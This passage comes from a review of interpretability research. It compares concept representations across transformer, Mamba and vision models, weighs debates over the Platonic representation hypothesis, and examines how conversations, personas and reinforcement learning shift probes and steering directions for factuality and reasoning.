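Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, report much stronger agreement. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each feature, they recorded only whether it was active, counting any strength above zero. They then measured the overlap between a Mamba feature m and a Pythia feature p with the Jaccard index:

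J(m, p) = (tokens where both are active) / (tokens where at least one is active)

In the table of four tokens, the transformer feature and Mamba feature 2 have an overlap of 1/3, because both are active on one token out of three. The researchers called a Mamba feature aligned if its overlap with at least one Pythia feature exceeded 0.35. By this standard, 12,285 of 12,288 Mamba features (99.98%) were aligned.

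The scores ranged only from 0.234 to 0.411. Even for the best-matched pair, both features were active on just 41% of the tokens where either was. The researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing this range and call them descriptive partitions of the data. With a cut-off of 0.42, the same scores would give an alignment rate of zero.

It is also unclear how much of this overlap is due to chance. If two unrelated features are active on shares a and b of the tokens, their expected overlap is about

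J = ab / (a + b − ab)

Two unrelated features would score 0.005 by chance if each is active on 1% of tokens, but 0.41 if each is active on 58%. A score of 0.41 would be strong evidence of a match between rare features, but no evidence of one between features that are active most of the time. The researchers suggest that future work establish a baseline from random pairs of features. But their score is the highest among many candidate pairs, so the baseline should also be the highest among many. One way to get it is to shuffle one model's passages so that they no longer line up with the other model's, then search for the best partners again.

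Pythia's dictionary had 32,768 features and Mamba's had 12,288, so each Mamba feature had more possible matches. The smaller dictionary may also have forced unrelated patterns into a single Mamba feature. One such feature responded to times in tables, slashes in web addresses and hyphens in school descriptions, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to the times. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited memory causes the mixing, but acknowledge that the difference in dictionary size could contribute.

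The range of scores is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, in which more than 30% of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.95 with a Mamba feature. Counting every activation above zero may explain part of the difference, because two features that are strong on the same tokens can still be weakly active on different tokens. The models and SAEs also differed.

The experiment therefore supports only the claim that every Mamba feature had a Pythia counterpart that was active on some of the same tokens. It doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the two models have "virtually identical latent geometries", because the Jaccard index doesn't measure geometry and no pair of features was close to identical.

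### Recovering a known geometry

With artificial data, researchers can work out in advance what a good predictor should represent. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and two kinds of recurrent network to predict sequences from random sources with a hidden state.

Suppose a source has two possible hidden states and stays in one of them. It emits the letter "a" 80% of the time in the first state and 20% of the time in the second. An ideal observer starts with a probability of 0.5 for the first state. After one "a", this becomes

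(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and after another it rises to 0.94. With three hidden states, the observer's belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. If the hidden state also changes over time, the points for different sequences can form an intricate pattern. For one of the sources, this pattern was a fractal.

The researchers looked for a single linear map, plus a constant, from a network's activations to the ideal observer's beliefs. The fit was close in both trained transformers and trained recurrent networks, but much worse in networks with random weights, so the geometry came from training. Two of the sources cannot be described exactly with a finite number of ordinary hidden states, but they have a compact exact description that uses the mathematics of quantum theory or a generalisation of it. The networks learned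 that compact geometry too, although they ran on ordinary computers and received only the sequences.

For these sources, recurrent networks learned the geometry without attention and untrained transformers didn't have it, so attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. But the evidence is correlational, because fitting a map doesn't show that the networks use these beliefs to make predictions. The test is also hard to extend to ordinary text, because nobody knows the ideal geometry for a concept such as "reason".

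### Training the same model twice

Random starting weights alone can produce differences between models, so a comparison of architectures has to take them into account. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. They matched individual neurons, the units in the feed-forward networks, using 100 million tokens. From each neuron's best correlation in another version, they subtracted its best correlation with random mixtures of that version's neurons, then averaged the result over the other four versions:

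excess(i) = average over versions of [max_j ρ(i, neuron j) − max_j ρ(i, mixture j)]

In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess above 0.5, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 small. These neurons usually had clear interpretations. For example, some responded to a particular letter or to a preceding comma, and one responded to medical text.

Other neurons could still carry the same information along different axes. Suppose one model has two uncorrelated neurons, x and y, with equal variance, while another has (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Every correlation between a neuron in one model and a neuron in the other is 0.71 or −0.71. Yet the second representation is a rotated or mirrored copy of the first, so their CKA is 1. Looking for the same neuron in two runs is therefore a stricter test than looking for the same concept.

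SAEs are meant to find features regardless of how those features line up with individual neurons, but training SAEs adds variation of its own. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model had an average match score of 0.81. The model and its activations were the same, so the difference came from training the SAEs. Some features matched almost perfectly, while others had no good match. If one SAE finds a feature for philosophical argument and another doesn't, we can't conclude that the model has changed or lacks the concept.

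Starting weights can also affect what a network learns, as van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, show with a theory of how two inputs move together or apart during training. It assumes that the network is flexible enough for its architecture not to constrain the result. If the initial weights are small, the final squared distance between the internal representations is

c × ‖x₂ − x₁‖ × ‖y₂ − y₁‖

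where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, y₁ and y₂ are the outputs the network should produce, and c is a constant that depends on how quickly different parts of the network learn. If two inputs call for the same output, y₂ − y₁ is zero and their representations merge, whatever the value of c. The architecture affects the scale, but the data determine which inputs end up close together. If the initial weights are large, the final distance depends on the inputs and the random start instead.

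The theory fitted the training of several architectures once the researchers adjusted two constants for each. But they tested it on small datasets, often of only two examples, and on networks that minimised squared error instead of predicting tokens. It gives a plausible reason why models agree, but it doesn't predict how much two language models will agree.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

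*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader claim that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this comparison, images and text are shadows of the same world.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three reasons why different models learn similar representations. Fewer representations suit a model that must perform many tasks. Larger models are more likely to find the best one. Training also favours simple solutions, which leaves fewer ways to fit the same data.

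A mathematical argument extends the link between word2vec and pointwise mutual information (PMI) to other kinds of data. With enough capacity and data, a model that learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs has vectors f that satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + constant

Now suppose every event in the world has exactly one picture and one caption. If two events occur together 40 times, so do their pictures and their captions. The PMI tables for pictures and captions are then identical, so a vision model and a language model learn the same dot products.

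To test for convergence, Huh and colleagues gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten nearest other pairs in each model and measured what fraction the two lists shared. Better language models generally shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. This is well above chance, since unrelated models would score about 0.01 with about 1,000 pairs. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference between the models.

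### How much similarity is due to chance?

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger models can appear to converge even when their representations are unrelated. One reason is that random vectors with many components tend to be nearly perpendicular and similar in length. The CKA tables of two unrelated wide models therefore look alike, with large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. This chance similarity grows roughly in proportion to d/n, the number of components divided by the number of texts.

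Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 scores to choose from, and deeper models give more chances for a high one.

To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, recomputed the highest score and repeated this many times. They used the results to set a threshold τ that unrelated representations exceed at most 5% of the time. The calibrated version of an observed score s is

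max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.5, for example.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation between shared neighbours and capability stayed near 0.85. As language models became more capable, they agreed more with vision models on which items were close to each other, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. They say it refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, because models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

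Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this calibration can remove a genuine trend. Its threshold comes from the best score over all layers, and some layers score high by chance. Suppose a larger model matches a vision model with a CKA of 0.6 at a layer where chance alone would give 0.2. The calibrated score would be 0.5 using that layer's own chance level, but only 0.27 if another layer raises the threshold to 0.45. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibration turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). The trend stayed positive when the researchers compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

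Neighbour overlap has a weakness too: it depends on how many items the researchers compare. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 captions, but the closest 0.01% of 100,000. Shi and colleagues report that another 2026 study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that overlap collapsed on larger sets and concluded that models share only coarse structure. They attribute at least part of the collapse to this change in percentage. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the set, overlap stayed nearly stable in some of their tests.

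*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates relations from distances at the local and global scales. Its global measure compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared between vision and language models joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the global measure mostly repeats the local one. The evidence that models agree on local neighbours is therefore stronger than the evidence that they agree on the overall arrangement.

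### Shared causes and shared mistakes

Mamba has no attention but learns features similar to those in transformers, which is evidence that attention isn't the source of these features. The models were trained on the same text to predict the next token, and the experiments on artificial sources make the shared text and task the more likely explanation. But Mamba and Pythia also share a tokeniser, a residual stream and training by gradient descent, so their similarity could come partly from what their architectures have in common.

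A better test would vary the data and the architecture separately. An experimenter could train a transformer and a Mamba model on news, and another of each on philosophy. If the two models trained on news had more similar representations of "reason" than the two transformers did, the data would matter more than the architecture. Repeating each run with several seeds would show how much of the difference was random.

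*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 162 existing vision models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. It summarised each model's representation of 22,248 images with 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. Untrained networks scored close to the minimum, so the recurrence depended on training. But no single difference in architecture, training objective or dataset explained which dimensions recurred.

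That result is some evidence that the dataset alone doesn't determine which dimensions a model learns. Different image collections may have enough in common to produce the same dimensions, but the experiment didn't test this. The most widely shared dimensions were the easiest to interpret. People found no clear pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Yet the less shared dimensions contributed about as much to each model's representation as the widely shared ones, so a large part of what a model learns may be particular to it. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) likewise reports convergence among models that predict how an environment changes, along with constraints tied to their architecture.

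Even strong agreement between models wouldn't make a concept correct, because a transformer and a Mamba model could learn the same myth from the same corpus. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models have similar structure but rejects the inference from this to an underlying Platonic reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the alignment may come from spurious correlations, and that the hypothesis needs a better explanation of what makes a representation about one thing rather than another.

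Even if models learn the same concept, that doesn't make it unavoidable. Huh and colleagues point out that researchers often want AI systems to reason like people and choose designs that suit the available hardware, either of which could make models more alike than they need to be. Their mathematical argument also requires images and text to carry the same information. They give the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of something easy to write but hard to show in a picture. "Reason" and "philosophy" are also hard to picture, so agreement between vision and language models is weak evidence about them. The evidence has to come mainly from models trained on text, which often share much of their training data.

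## Does a concept keep its representation when the context changes?

A word's embedding is the same in every text, but the layers turn it into a contextual representation, a vector that depends on the context. In "The reason for the delay was fog" and "Human reason has limits", attention adds information from "The" to the vector for "reason" in the first sentence and from "Human" in the second, so the two vectors become different.

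The residual stream is the embedding plus the layers' outputs, so subtracting the vector for "reason" in one sense from its vector in the other cancels the embedding. Any difference at that position between "reason" as a cause and "reason" as a faculty therefore comes from the layers' outputs.

A word's vector must change somewhat with context to reflect the word's sense. A concept could still be stable if it kept its relations to other concepts, or if a probe trained in one context still detected it in another. The experiments below test both possibilities with the model's weights fixed, so they don't cover changes from further training, such as reinforcement learning.

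### How a prompt moves a word

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured this movement in 23 base models (models without post-training) from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They placed each word in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five others that asked about its category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. The word came last, so the model had already read the framing when it reached the word. The displacement of word w under prompt τ is

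φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀)

where r is the vector at the word's position and τ₀ is the neutral prompt.

Suppose the prompt about feelings moves "belief" by (1, 1) and "carpet" by (1, −1). The average displacement is (1, 0), at 45 degrees to each. Adding (1, 0) to both words would reproduce the movement they share but miss the second coordinate, where they move in opposite directions.

Across about 1,000 words, Hu and colleagues found no dominant direction of movement. In the four models they examined for this, the direction along which the displacements varied most accounted for only 7% to 15% of their variation. But this calculation subtracts the average displacement first, so it ignores any movement that all the words share. A second measure, the mean squared angle between a word's displacement and the average direction, includes the shared movement. It was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians,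 which corresponds to a typical angle of about 38 to 50 degrees, whereas unrelated directions would typically be about 90 degrees apart. So a prompt moves words partly in the same direction, but each word also has a large movement of its own. The researchers likewise call steering with a single vector a useful approximation that discards meaningful variation.

Some of that variation depends on how abstract a word is. People have rated thousands of English words for concreteness on a scale from 1 to 5, with "belief" at 1.19 and "carpet" at 4.96. In the same four models, at three depths each, more abstract words tended to move in directions further from the average (the rank correlation between concreteness and the angle from the average direction ranged from −0.21 to −0.41). In Qwen2.5-7B, the directions of abstract words also differed more from one another than those of concrete words did,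 so abstract words weren't simply sharing a different direction.

These correlations are modest. Squaring them shows that concreteness accounts for only 4% to 17% of the variation in the ranking, so it is a poor guide to any particular word's rank. Abstract words didn't consistently move further, either, with correlations between concreteness and distance ranging from −0.13 to 0.22. Words moved less when many other words had similar meanings, and this relationship was more consistent, with correlations of −0.22 to −0.32.

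Hu and colleagues suggest that abstract words move in more varied directions because they lack strong links to perception, but didn't test this explanation. "Reason" and "philosophy" are abstract, so the result is weak evidence that their movements would be less typical than those of "carpet".

### Do the relations among concepts stay the same?

Hu and colleagues propose that concepts are stable because their relations to one another stay consistent, and flexible because context moves each one differently. Their main evidence is that one model's displacements help predict another's. To predict how "reason" moves in model B, they average the movements of other words j in B, weighted by how similarly those words move to "reason" in model A:

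φ̂_B(w) = Σ s_A(w, j) φ_B(j) / Σ |s_A(w, j)|

Here s_A is the cosine between two displacements in A. The predictions were clearly better than chance for both the size of each movement and the word-specific part of its direction. With shuffled weights, they were close to chance. Most pairs of models also had a CKA above 0.7 for the arrangement of concepts within a given prompt.

Both results compare two models in the same context. The proposal also requires the relations between concepts to stay the same within one model when the context changes. These comparisons don't test that, because if a prompt rearranged concepts in the same way in every model, the models would still match.

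Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, found changes of exactly this kind. They told Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, then built directions for 33 contrasts, such as good–bad and soft–hard, separately under each instruction. They also scored 9,493 common words on each contrast. The relation between political and moral scores depended on the instruction:

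| Instruction | Correlation between "liberal" and "good" scores |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| Helpful AI assistant | 0.21 |
| Liberal Democrat | 0.75 |
| Conservative Republican | −0.79 |

Switching between a liberal and a conservative persona changed the relations between contrasts in much the same way in eight models from four families. For each pair of contrasts, the researchers subtracted the cosine under the conservative persona from the cosine under the liberal one. These differences had an average correlation of 0.84 between models.

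Most of the geometry was preserved. "Lawyer" stayed close to "attorney", and the contrast between kind and cruel stayed close to the contrast between good and bad. The relations that changed most were those on which political viewpoints differ, so the proposal that relations are stable holds better for some concepts than for others.

Steering experiments suggest that these changes affect the model's judgements. Kozlowski and colleagues steered the model along one contrast, such as soft–hard, and measured how it rated words on another, such as good–bad. When two contrasts were more closely aligned under the liberal persona than under the conservative one, steering along the first generally affected ratings on the second more under the liberal persona too (correlation 0.69). An instruction to answer as a philosopher might also change how "reason" relates to "emotion" or "wisdom", but the experiment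 covered only political personas and a neutral assistant.

### Relations supplied by the prompt

A prompt can also give familiar words relations they never had in training. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of words produced by stepping between neighbouring squares. The model had to predict a valid next word without seeing the grid.

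After enough steps, the average vectors for the words formed a recognisable grid when the researchers plotted their two main directions of variation. On a separate ring of words, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their usual meanings suggest, but on nearly opposite sides in layer 26, as the ring required. To measure the change, the researchers summed the squared distances between words that were neighbours in the graph:

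E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and h is a word's average vector. This sum, called the Dirichlet energy, fell as the list grew longer. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy rose sharply. The researchers took this as evidence that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict.

Words with a strong existing structure behaved differently. When the ring put the days of the week in a scrambled order, the two main directions of variation still showed the calendar order, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. The model did learn to follow the scrambled order in its predictions, so it had added the new relations without erasing the old ones.

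Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a simpler explanation of the grid. As in the "Bertrand Russell" circuit, some attention heads copy information from the previous token. In these lists that token is always a neighbour, so over many occurrences each word's average vector becomes a mixture of itself and its neighbours. Mixing alone can bring neighbours together. Suppose three words form a line, a–b–c, and start as perpendicular vectors of length 1, so every pair has a squared distance of 2. Adding the average of each word's neighbours gives

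a′ = a + b

b′ = b + (a + c)/2

c′ = c + b

The squared distance between neighbours falls to 0.5, while the squared distance between a′ and c′ stays at 2. The line now appears in the geometry, although nothing computed its shape. Arditi obtained a clear grid by applying the same step once to 16 random vectors.

Ablations partly support this account. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the 32 heads that most strongly copied from the previous token disrupted the grid and cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.30. Removing 32 induction heads, which look up what followed the current word earlier in the text, cut accuracy to about 0.40 but left the grid visible, so a visible grid was not enough for good predictions. Removing 32 random heads lowered accuracy only to about 0.85. Arditi acknowledges that simple mixing doesn't explain why the grid appears only after a long list, since the copying heads work from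 the start.

Models may also make little use of the new geometry in other tasks. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in four open-weight models. The models predicted well when they continued the list directly, but poorly when the list was in the user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply, even though the geometry was about equally clear in both cases. The models also struggled to apply a rule such as "move two squares down", though they did much better when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the learned representations are largely "inert", meaning that a probe can read them but the model makes little use of them.

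In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) report some evidence on the other side. They mixed lists from a grid and a ring that used the same words, and found both structures in perpendicular parts of Llama 3.1 8B's activations. They then took the average difference between activations on grid lists and ring lists, and added it to the model's activations while it read new ring lists. This moved the model's predictions about 45% of the way towards the grid, while random vectors and vectors built from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The steering worked less well for connections that the current list had never shown, which suggests copying still matters. Kowalyshyn and colleagues think copying and a more general representation of the graph work together.

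### A factuality probe on opposite day

A more direct test for concept directions is to train a probe in one context and apply it in another. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, did this with yes/no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B each question with both possible answers and trained a linear probe on the vector at "Yes" or "No" to separate true answers from false ones. They then tested the probe later in a conversation. They measured the margin, which is the probe's score for the true answer minus its score for the false one, summed over the questions. A negative margin means the probe tends to rank false answers as more factual than true ones.

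In the simplest test, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples of reversed answers followed. The margin then became negative on new science questions. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Both reversals also occurred in Qwen3 14B, though less cleanly.

The probe may never have measured factuality alone. Let F be 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let E be 1 for the answer that the conversation calls for and −1 for the other. In ordinary question-answering, F and E are always equal, so training can't separate them. It might settle on

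score = F + 2E

This gives true answers a score of 3 and false ones −3. On opposite day, a true answer has F = 1 and E = −1, so it scores −1, while a false answer scores 1. The probe now scores false answers above true ones, although the part of the activation that carries F is unchanged.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a more robust probe on ordinary and opposite-day examples together, so that it could not rely on the expected answer. They tested it on two longer conversations: a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious, and one in which the model discussed the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. Gemma had written neither conversation, so the researchers inserted the text as though it had.

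The robust probe still reversed on questions related to each conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), but it continued to separate true answers from false ones on general facts. The model's own accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. Holding the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself gave similar results. The chakra case is clearer because the correct answers to questions about a model's consciousness are open to dispute.

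Other tests varied the model's role in the conversation. In a scripted debate between two copies of a language model, one argued that it was conscious and the other that it wasn't. After a few turns, the probe's readings on consciousness questions alternated depending on which side was speaking. Adding a reply to the end of the chakra conversation in which the model criticised its earlier claims moved the readings partway back. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the readings on related questions, and one about a conscious language model changed them somewhat more.

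Model size also made a difference. Gemma 3 12B showed similar but weaker reversals, while the 4B model showed little reliable change. The 4B model may have changed less because it was worse at using a long conversation, not because its concepts were more stable. Qwen3 14B couldn't provide a comparison for the longer conversations. It answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly with no conversation before them, so there was no reliable baseline.

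### Opposite effects from one steering vector

To test for a causal effect, Lampinen and colleagues trained another probe on the token just before the answer to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes" or "No", then steered the model along the probe's direction. With no earlier conversation, this pushed the model towards "Yes". After the chakra conversation, the same steering pushed its answers on chakra questions towards "No". In the consciousness conversation, the effect stayed roughly the same.

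A fixed vector can have opposite effects because later layers combine it with other information. Suppose the score for "Yes" depends on the product xr, where steering changes x and the conversation sets r. Adding 1 to x changes the score by

(x + 1)r − xr = r

The score rises if r is 1 and falls if r is −1. This is only an illustration, since the researchers didn't identify the mechanism in Gemma. But it explains why testing a steering vector in short prompts may not reveal its effect in a long conversation, even if steering is otherwise reliable.

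The steering result doesn't show that the direction from the original factuality probe affects behaviour, because the steering direction comes from a different position in the text. Lampinen and colleagues also note that they tested few conversations and concepts, and that asking a question may change the role the model is playing.

### A changed concept or a changed role?

These reversals may mean that the model's concept of truth changes during the conversation, but the change doesn't seem to be complete. After the chakra conversation, the probe still ranked true answers about science above false ones, so particular claims had moved to the other side of the direction, rather than the direction simply reversing its meaning.

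Lampinen and colleagues favour the interpretation that the model takes on a role and represents claims as that role would treat them. The probe would then measure something narrower than "factual", such as "true according to the current speaker". This fits the debate, where the probe's readings changed with each speaker. It also fits the weak effect of stories, which the model narrates without adopting a position. And it explains why general facts are still represented as factual, because someone who believes in chakras can also agree that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum.

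As in the conversations, political personas changed how probes classified disputed statements but largely not ordinary ones. Kozlowski and colleagues trained truth and morality probes on uncontroversial statements with no persona, then applied them while the model was instructed to adopt a liberal or conservative persona. Accuracy on uncontroversial statements stayed high, although one truth probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona. On controversial statements, the readings shifted toward the persona's views. The morality probes gave conservative positions a median probability of being acceptable of 67% to 97% under the conservative persona, depending on the probe, but only 3% to 21% under the liberal one.

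Some probes don't reverse in conversation. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models over ten turns, with each model instructed towards one of two poles, such as high or low interest. From the second turn on, the probes separated the poles in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the separation was statistically significant in 31. The role-play reading could explain why these results differ from the factuality results. A probe for a state that the model has been told to adopt should follow the role, so a change of role wouldn't make the probe wrong.

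Role-play could still involve real changes in representation. The persona instructions changed relations between concepts as well as the scores of individual statements, and the effects of steering changed accordingly. A model might keep one representation of what is generally true and another of what the current speaker accepts, or it might have a single representation that changes with the speaker. To tell these apart, an experimenter could keep the chakra conversation fixed and ask what a physics textbook would say about the same claims. If a probe could still recover the textbook's answers, and changing the representation it read also changed the model's answers about the textbook, the model would have kept the general facts available while playing the role.

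The same ambiguity could affect a probe for problems that call for reasoning. In ordinary training examples, puzzles usually have worked answers and trivia questions have short ones, so the probe might detect the expected style of response instead of the type of problem. Adding prompts that ask for a quick guess at a puzzle, or a long explanation of a trivial fact, would separate the two. But the robust factuality probe was trained similarly and still reversed on the topics under discussion. So the reasoning probe would also need testing late in a conversation, on problems the conversation had already presented as matters of calculation or opinion.

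## Is there a representation of "reason" or "philosophy"?

The word "reason" is the easiest of the three senses to find in a model, because any model that treats it as a single token has an embedding for it. To look for the class of problems or the activity, most researchers start from the problems themselves or from the text that models write while solving them.

### Problems that call for reasoning

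In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025), Hong, Zhou and colleagues claim that one direction in the residual stream controls whether a model reasons or recalls. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (LLaMA3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2), each with and without instruction tuning. Their reasoning questions included school maths problems in several languages. Their memory questions included simple factual questions and the humanities sections of a Chinese exam benchmark. They also used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. They had GPT-4o score each MMLU-Pro question from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning), then divided the questions into two groups at 0.5.

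The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from these two groups at the last token of the question, just before the model answers. It separated the groups across subjects, languages and answer formats. Programming tasks, which the researchers expected to need both abilities, fell near the boundary. In LLaMA3, a question's position along the direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's score. Some correlation is unsurprising, because the same scores helped sort the questions into groups.

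Hong and colleagues then steered the four base models, adding the direction on reasoning questions and subtracting it on memory questions. They tuned the strength of the steering on separate questions. Accuracy rose in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset and stayed the same in the other two. The gains varied widely. On the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro, Gemma 2 improved from 29.2% to 44.7%, but Mistral only from 20.8% to 21.7%.

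Subtracting the direction steadily improved accuracy on the memory half of MMLU-Pro but lowered it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with altered numbers. This rules out a vector that makes the model better at everything. Accuracy fell less on GSM8K, the published problems that GSM-Symbolic alters, and a slight subtraction raised it. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen some of the GSM8K problems in training and could answer them from memory. The two sets have nearly the same vocabulary, so wording can't easily explain the difference in results. But the altered problems might also be more sensitive to any disturbance, and a vector that encourages longer written working could help with maths and hurt recall.

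One of their examples comes close to changing how the model frames a problem. LLaMA3 was asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher. It began to calculate, quartered the wavelength and wrongly concluded that the speed falls to a quarter. After the researchers steered it towards memory, it answered that the speed of sound doesn't depend on frequency. This was one of 184 questions that LLaMA3 had answered incorrectly and whose activations lay on the opposite side from GPT-4o's label. Steering them to the other side raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. Since the researchers had selected only wrong answers, accuracy could not have fallen, and any intervention that changed the answers would probably have corrected a few.

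It is also debatable whether the second group of questions measures memorisation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as reproducing a sequence of tokens almost exactly, usually succeeding only when the wording changes little. A model that can name the capital of Peru however we phrase the question has done something more flexible. The subject of a question also doesn't reliably show whether answering it requires reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* gives the example of a benchmark item on logical fallacies that a model can answer by recalling a definition.

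### Perfect separation, and a word count that nearly matches it

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested the single-direction claim on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers and activations of 1,024 numbers. The test used 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions. In a first version, prompt length alone could almost perfectly separate the groups, because the maths problems were longer. Nabi therefore chose prompts so that the two groups had similar distributions of length, and compared several classifiers:

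| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | 64.8% | 0.665 |
| Weighted word counts | 96.0% | 0.991 |
| One direction in the activations | 99.75% | 1.000 |
| Probe using all 1,024 components | 99.75% | 1.000 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 48.8% | 0.482 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen maths problem scores higher than a randomly chosen factual question, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The word-count classifier uses a standard weighting called TF-IDF. In its basic form, it multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a prompt by

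log(N / n)

where N is the number of prompts and n is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every prompt gets a weight of zero, while a word found in only a few gets a large one.

The word-count classifier ignores word order and uses no language model, yet it made only about 16 errors in 400 prompts, compared with one for the direction. Almost all of the direction's accuracy can therefore be achieved without a concept of reasoning. Its small advantage could come from phrasing or word order just as easily as from the kind of thinking a problem requires. The direction also had an AUROC of about 0.99 in the first layer, where the model has done very little processing.

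Nabi argues that the distinction is effectively one-dimensional, since a single direction did as well as the full probe. But the task is so easy that both methods reach the maximum score, so comparing them shows little about how they differ. Nabi accepts that the result concerns these two groups of prompts and doesn't establish a general direction for reasoning.

The same objection applies less strongly to Hong and colleagues, because their direction worked across languages that share few words, but numerals and requests for a calculation still occur in every language. A harder test would use prompts with nearly the same words but different demands. A model can probably recall the answer to the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. If we change the puzzle so that the boat holds all three, the model can't rely on the usual answer. A direction for reasoning should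 separate the two versions, which word counts could barely do.

### The direction before and after reinforcement learning

Nabi also compared the model with a version trained by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several answers to each problem and makes the model more likely to produce those that score above their average. In each version, the direction separated the two groups perfectly, but the two directions differed. The cosine between them averaged 0.453 over the layers, an angle of about 63 degrees, and fell as low as 0.17. Directions from trained probes gave almost the same average, 0.445.

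A cosine of 0.45 is still far above chance, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. If the groups' averages stayed the same distance apart in the new model, their separation along the old direction would be 45% of that distance. That might be enough to tell the groups apart, but Nabi tested each direction only on the version it came from. The change may also not be specific to reasoning. In the last layer, the two versions' activations for the same prompt had an average cosine of only 0.49, so the representation as a whole had changed.

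It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning is the only difference between the two versions. The *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger* lists Qwen3-0.6B as the starting point for GRPO. That release had already been post-trained: *Qwen3-0.6B + GRPO on GSM8K*, a page for another model derived from it, reports baseline scores with its thinking mode on and off. Qwen3-0.6B-Base is a separate release, which the *Model Card for sft-gsm8k* lists as its starting point. Nabi calls the first version "base" without identifying the release. If it was Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO is the only training that separates the two versions, but if it was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the difference also includes all of Qwen's post-training.

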